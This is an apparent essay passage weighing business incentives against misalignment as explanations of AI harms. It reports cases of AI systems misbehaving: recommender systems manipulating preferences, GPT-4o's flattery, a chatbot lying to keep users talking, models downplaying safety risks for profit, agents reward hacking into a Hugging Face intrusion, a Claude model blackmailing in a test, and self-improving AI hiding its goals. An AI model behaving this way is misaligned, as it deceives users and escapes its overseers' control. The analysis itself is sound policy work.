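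Some researchers call both gaps misalignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists eight ways an assistant can be misaligned, including favouring the developer at the user's expense. But Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, cites Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's observation that the usual accounts of alignment have tended to leave out this kind of misalignment. The history of the term may explain why. According to Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, researchers worried about very advanced AI began using the phrase "AI alignment" around 2016, and others later applied it to chatbots that follow instructions and to technology that is good for society.

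Vague instructions make the distinction even harder to draw. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, So (2026) asked eight models to review safety documents for an invented manufacturer. One document showed near-accidents at least three and a half times as often on the third shift as on the others, which a manager attributed to better reporting. When given no business goal, the models recommended telling the board about the problems in these documents 74.4% of the time. When their instructions made profit the main objective, they did so 60.5% of the time, even though the same instructions warned them not to miss serious risks.

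An owner who cared only about profit would say these models had done their job, but one who wanted to make money without seriously injuring anyone would disagree. The word "profit" may not be essential, because in a follow-up test an instruction to use sound business judgement made models dismiss risks nearly as often. An instruction about safety made almost no difference. Three of the eight models in the main experiment hardly reacted to the profit goal, so developers can apparently train this tendency away or avoid creating it.

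Even "what the company wants" can mean several things. In the experiments for *Loyalty Capture* (2026), models that reported to a chief executive put the executive's interests ahead of the firm's. When the executive's bonus depended on short-term earnings, the models raised those earnings by cutting long-term investment.

### Russell's argument about feeds

Alignment researchers had been using social media feeds as an example for years when Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin called them humanity's "first contact" with AI in 2023. The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who mainly studies how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that software rewarded for clicks has a more effective strategy than finding posts a person likes. It can "change the user's preferences so that they become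 more predictable", and then show that person whatever they now reliably click on.

In an invented example, a man clicks on 10 of every 100 posts in a varied feed. He clicks on only 5 of every 100 angry political posts at first, but after reading 200 of them he becomes a partisan and clicks on 20 of every 100. Over 1,000 posts, the varied feed gets 100 clicks and the angry feed gets 170, with 10 from the first 200 posts and 160 from the other 800. Software built to get only the next click will keep the feed varied, because 10% is higher than 5%. Software that learns to maximise clicks over all 1,000 posts would be rewarded for making him a partisan, even if none of its engineers has thought of doing so.

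Frances Haugen blamed Facebook for choosing engagement as its goal. Russell objects more broadly to giving a machine any fixed objective and leaving it to find the means. His reasoning would also apply to a charity's software that maximised donations, if the software could raise more by changing the donors themselves.

But Russell went much further, listing a resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences. Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. Changing people is hard, so a system would probably gain more by showing them what they already like. Freitas-Groff added that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may make their viewing easier to predict without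 changing what they want.

Much depends on whether the software plans ahead. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), recommender systems were traditionally short-sighted, but YouTube, Meta and others had begun using reinforcement learning to raise engagement over longer periods. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Freitas-Groff's post noted that Facebook had tried such a method on its notifications.

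Carroll, Russell and colleagues simulated users whose tastes shifted with what they saw. A long-sighted recommender system drove everyone's tastes towards the same point, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. When the researchers penalised a system for moving tastes away from where random recommendations would have led them, it manipulated users less and still engaged them. But the researchers' own model determined how the simulated users changed, and the paper concedes that the extent of real manipulation "has yet to be measured".

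Russell had become more careful by July 2023, when he testified to the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Sam Altman in May. In his statement, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he said that "theoretical analysis and simulations" suggest recommender systems manipulate people. He offered only common sense to support the further step from making users more predictable to making them more extreme. He also complained that company secrecy makes large experiments impossible, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) names outsiders' lack of access as a main obstacle. Public data can help a little. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) used data on Amazon's books to examine whether recommendations had made it harder for readers to change their preferences, though the data can't show what the same readers would have chosen without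 recommendations.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, reviewed the evidence for a loop in which clicks change the feed, the feed changes people's beliefs, and their beliefs change what they click on. Researchers had found each effect somewhere, but the effects were usually small or appeared only in certain conditions, and nobody had shown the complete loop on a real platform. The three-month experiment during the 2020 election doesn't support Russell either, because chronological feeds made people no less polarised. Stray and colleagues allow that a feed might change a few people a great deal, or many people slowly over years, and most studies would miss both.

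Russell explained well what a reward for clicks encourages, but he gave weak evidence about what feeds had already done. The evidence for his argument is stronger for chatbots. Micah Carroll, who led the feed simulations, later worked with Williams on the experiment in which a model learned to manipulate the 2% of simulated users who would reward manipulation. Even in that experiment, the model found users who were already easy to exploit rather than making them so.

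### The flattering update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o looks mostly like a control failure, because OpenAI wanted a helpful assistant and got a flattering one. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) describes the general problem as a conflict between two things developers want from a chatbot, rapport with the user and truthfulness, in which training can favour rapport too much.

That doesn't explain why OpenAI launched the model when some of its expert testers thought it seemed off. The engagement argument helps explain this, because a company that competes for users has a reason to trust what users like over what a few testers feel. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy and a better reward to close the control gap, but to deal with the incentive, it would have to stop letting popularity with users outweigh its testers' concerns.

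### A teenager and a companion

The engagement argument explains a teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot much better than misalignment does. Vecchione and colleagues count a warm manner and humanlike cues among the features that companies deliberately choose. If a company sells companionship and gives its chatbot these features, a teenager's attachment to it may mean that the product is working as designed.

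Some of what such chatbots write still looks like a control failure. One told Jane Doe's son that it had cut itself and that this felt good. A company may gain from a boy's loyalty to its chatbot, but it's hard to see what it gains from that message, and probably nobody at the company wanted the chatbot to send it.

However, if a company wants users to become attached to its model, engineers who get better at controlling the model could make the attachment worse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes this point about feeds, arguing that better predictions may speed up the harm when the objective is bad. Telling people how the feed works does little to help, since they can understand how it influences them and still be influenced.

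Lange proposes giving developers a fiduciary duty, which Harris asked the Senate to impose on platforms in 2019. In Lange's view, a developer whose chatbot presents itself as caring about someone, and invites that person to rely on it, has in effect promised to act in their interest. The developer then owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour. If the developer's wish for engagement conflicts with that loyalty, it must eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop.

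A company can breach such a duty without harming anyone, which would matter in court because the month-long trials of chatbots found little average harm. But a judge would still have to decide whether a chatbot's warmth comforts a lonely person or keeps them lonely. Evidence might come from the research that *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls for, on what repeated conversations do to people over time instead of whether each reply is good. The paper also warns against treating continued use as proof that people benefit, a mistake it finds in recommender systems designed for "long-term value".

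### The July intrusion

The engagement argument in its strict form doesn't apply to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because consumers weren't using the agents that carried it out. The misalignment argument does apply, since OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as unintended and discusses them under reward hacking, the usual term for a model's cheating at its task.

The report also describes persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when a task is hard, so here too a company has a commercial incentive, though it is to train persistence rather than to hold anyone's attention. The same agent may also keep trying when the obstacle is a security barrier.

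The misalignment argument on its own leaves out the choices that made the attack possible. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it wasn't relying on them where it tested its most capable hacking agents. The case supports both stronger containment and training that doesn't reward cheating, but a ban on designing chatbots for engagement would have made no difference.

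### AI that improves itself

Jha and colleagues explain the fear of self-improving AI. A system that pursues a goal can usually achieve more of it by becoming more capable. If its goal conflicts with what people want, it also has a reason to hide the conflict until people can no longer interfere. The July agents are only partial evidence of this danger, because they were trying to get the answers to a test.

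A charity with no customers could build a self-improving AI system and lose control of it, so the danger doesn't depend on engagement. The critics' broader suspicion of incentives can help explain why a company might hand its research over to AI before anyone knows how to check the results. The remedies that follow are limits on self-improvement, outside checks, and research into a model's actual goals.

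Some remedies for one danger could increase another. Jha and colleagues give the example of work to stop models from making things up. People who worry about misinformation welcome this work, but it also makes models more competent, which people who fear a takeover may not want without other safeguards. A chatbot that understood a distressed teenager better might cause a similar disagreement, because understanding people also makes it easier to manipulate them.

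### Do incentives explain too much?

The engagement argument is hard to test because critics can use it to explain both why OpenAI would release a flattering model (to attract users) and why it would later withdraw it (to avoid losing them).

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) think the trouble "runs deeper" than any one platform's incentives. Platforms try to learn what people want by watching what they do, and people often do things they later regret. If so, even a charity that ran a video site purely for its viewers' good could hook them if it judged their good by what they watched.

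The critics' best reply is to claim less and ask for evidence of what companies chose. When Facebook weakened its filter for posts that were "bad for the world", it had measured the effects on both harm and use, and it chose engagement. No comparable evidence about GPT-4o is public, so critics should be less confident about OpenAI's motive.

Another objection, which is correct, is that removing advertising would not make a model's goals safe. Claude carries no ads, yet Anthropic's researchers got a Claude model to blackmail a fictional employee in a test. Financial incentives affect how hard a company looks for such faults and whether it delays a release to fix them, but even a company with ideal incentives would need to know how to train a safe model. Lange makes the converse point that working only on a model's behaviour does not affect its developer's choices.

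### Who takes the blame

Critics often complain that the misalignment argument shifts blame from companies to machines. The headline of Cameron (2026), *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, makes the agent sound responsible rather than OpenAI. California's lawyers objected to this kind of language. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, focuses instead on business incentives. It argues that the need for revenue leads online platforms to moderate as little as they can, and that the makers of general-purpose models have a similar incentive to restrict their models as little as possible.

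Explaining a machine's behaviour doesn't have to excuse its owner, and California uses OpenAI's knowledge of how its models behave as evidence against the company. Blaming only the company would also be a mistake, because it suggests that a more careful company would have been safe, and nobody can yet promise that with a self-improving system.

### People who never open the app

The campaign against chatbots has focused on children. Its argument has been harder to apply to adults, and is even harder to apply to people who don't use the product at all.

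Korinek and Balwit use the economist's term externality for a harm to people who neither agreed to it nor were compensated for it. Their examples include job applicants rejected by a biased program, workers whose wages fall when AI replaces them, and a public whose politics deteriorates. The night workers in So's invented factory also belong on this list, because their safety depends on a model they may never see. A fiduciary duty to users would not protect any of these people.

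The misalignment argument covers more bystanders than the engagement argument, because a loss of control would also harm people who had never opened ChatGPT. But it leaves out most workers, since a model that does a clerk's job exactly as instructed is aligned with the company that lays her off. It also leaves out a fraudster's victims if the chatbot does what the fraudster asks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* would count this as favouring the user at society's expense. Korinek and Balwit want society to weigh such losses, which companies have little reason to do by themselves. They don't want to eliminate every externality, since a tool that displaces some workers may still be worth having.

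### What if people like it?

Many users say chatbots comfort them, and critics can make that comfort sound like a symptom. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) offers a mathematical version of the objection. In its model, a chatbot that wants conversation tells people whether they need emotional support. It always says so to people who do need it, and sometimes lies to people who don't. Let p be the chance that a person needs support, and x how likely this must seem before they will talk. If p is below x, the chatbot gains most by lying to people who are fine at this rate:

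lie rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x

If p is 0.3 and x is 0.6, the chatbot lies to about 29% of the people who are fine. Half of all users talk to it, whereas nobody would without its messages. The average user still scores 0.42 on the model's scale, the same as with no chatbot, because the help some people get makes up for the time others waste.

This defence is weaker than it looks. With the same numbers, a chatbot that always told the truth would bring the average to 0.54, so the lies wipe out everything that users could have gained. The model also assumes that people know how often the chatbot lies and allow for it, which a lonely 14-year-old would probably struggle to do.

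*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) considers the objection that people may choose a flattering AI over one that puts their longer-term interests first, just as they have stuck with engagement-driven media despite its costs. It replies that the damage could create pressure for change. It might, but change could be slow. Thirteen years passed between Harris's slide deck at Google and Meta's settlement with the states.

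### Competition as a common cause

The prisoner's dilemma that pushes companies to release untested models also pushes them to flatter users, because a company that refuses may lose users to a competitor that flatters them. El and Zou call this kind of trade "Moloch's Bargain", meaning competitive success gained by sacrificing alignment. Competition therefore makes both the loyalty gap and the control gap harder to close.

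Competition alone doesn't create either gap. A monopoly that sold ads would still earn more when people stayed longer, and Facebook's formula would have promoted outrage even without rivals. Similarly, a government laboratory with no competitors could still train a model with the wrong goals, although it would have more time to notice.

Competition is not always harmful. Korinek and Balwit point out that societies let companies hurt one another's business as long as customers benefit and everyone obeys the law. It is more useful to ask which kinds of competition to rule out. If every company had to drop manipulative goodbyes on the same day, none would lose users to a rival that still used them. A rule requiring outside approval before any company tested agents with their safeguards off would work in much the same way.

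A rule on self-improving AI would need to apply more widely than a rule on manipulative AI companions, though. A state can protect its own teenagers from a manipulative companion by regulating the apps sold there. A rule on self-improving AI would protect the state much less if developers elsewhere could ignore it, because an agent that escapes from a foreign laboratory can attack computers anywhere.
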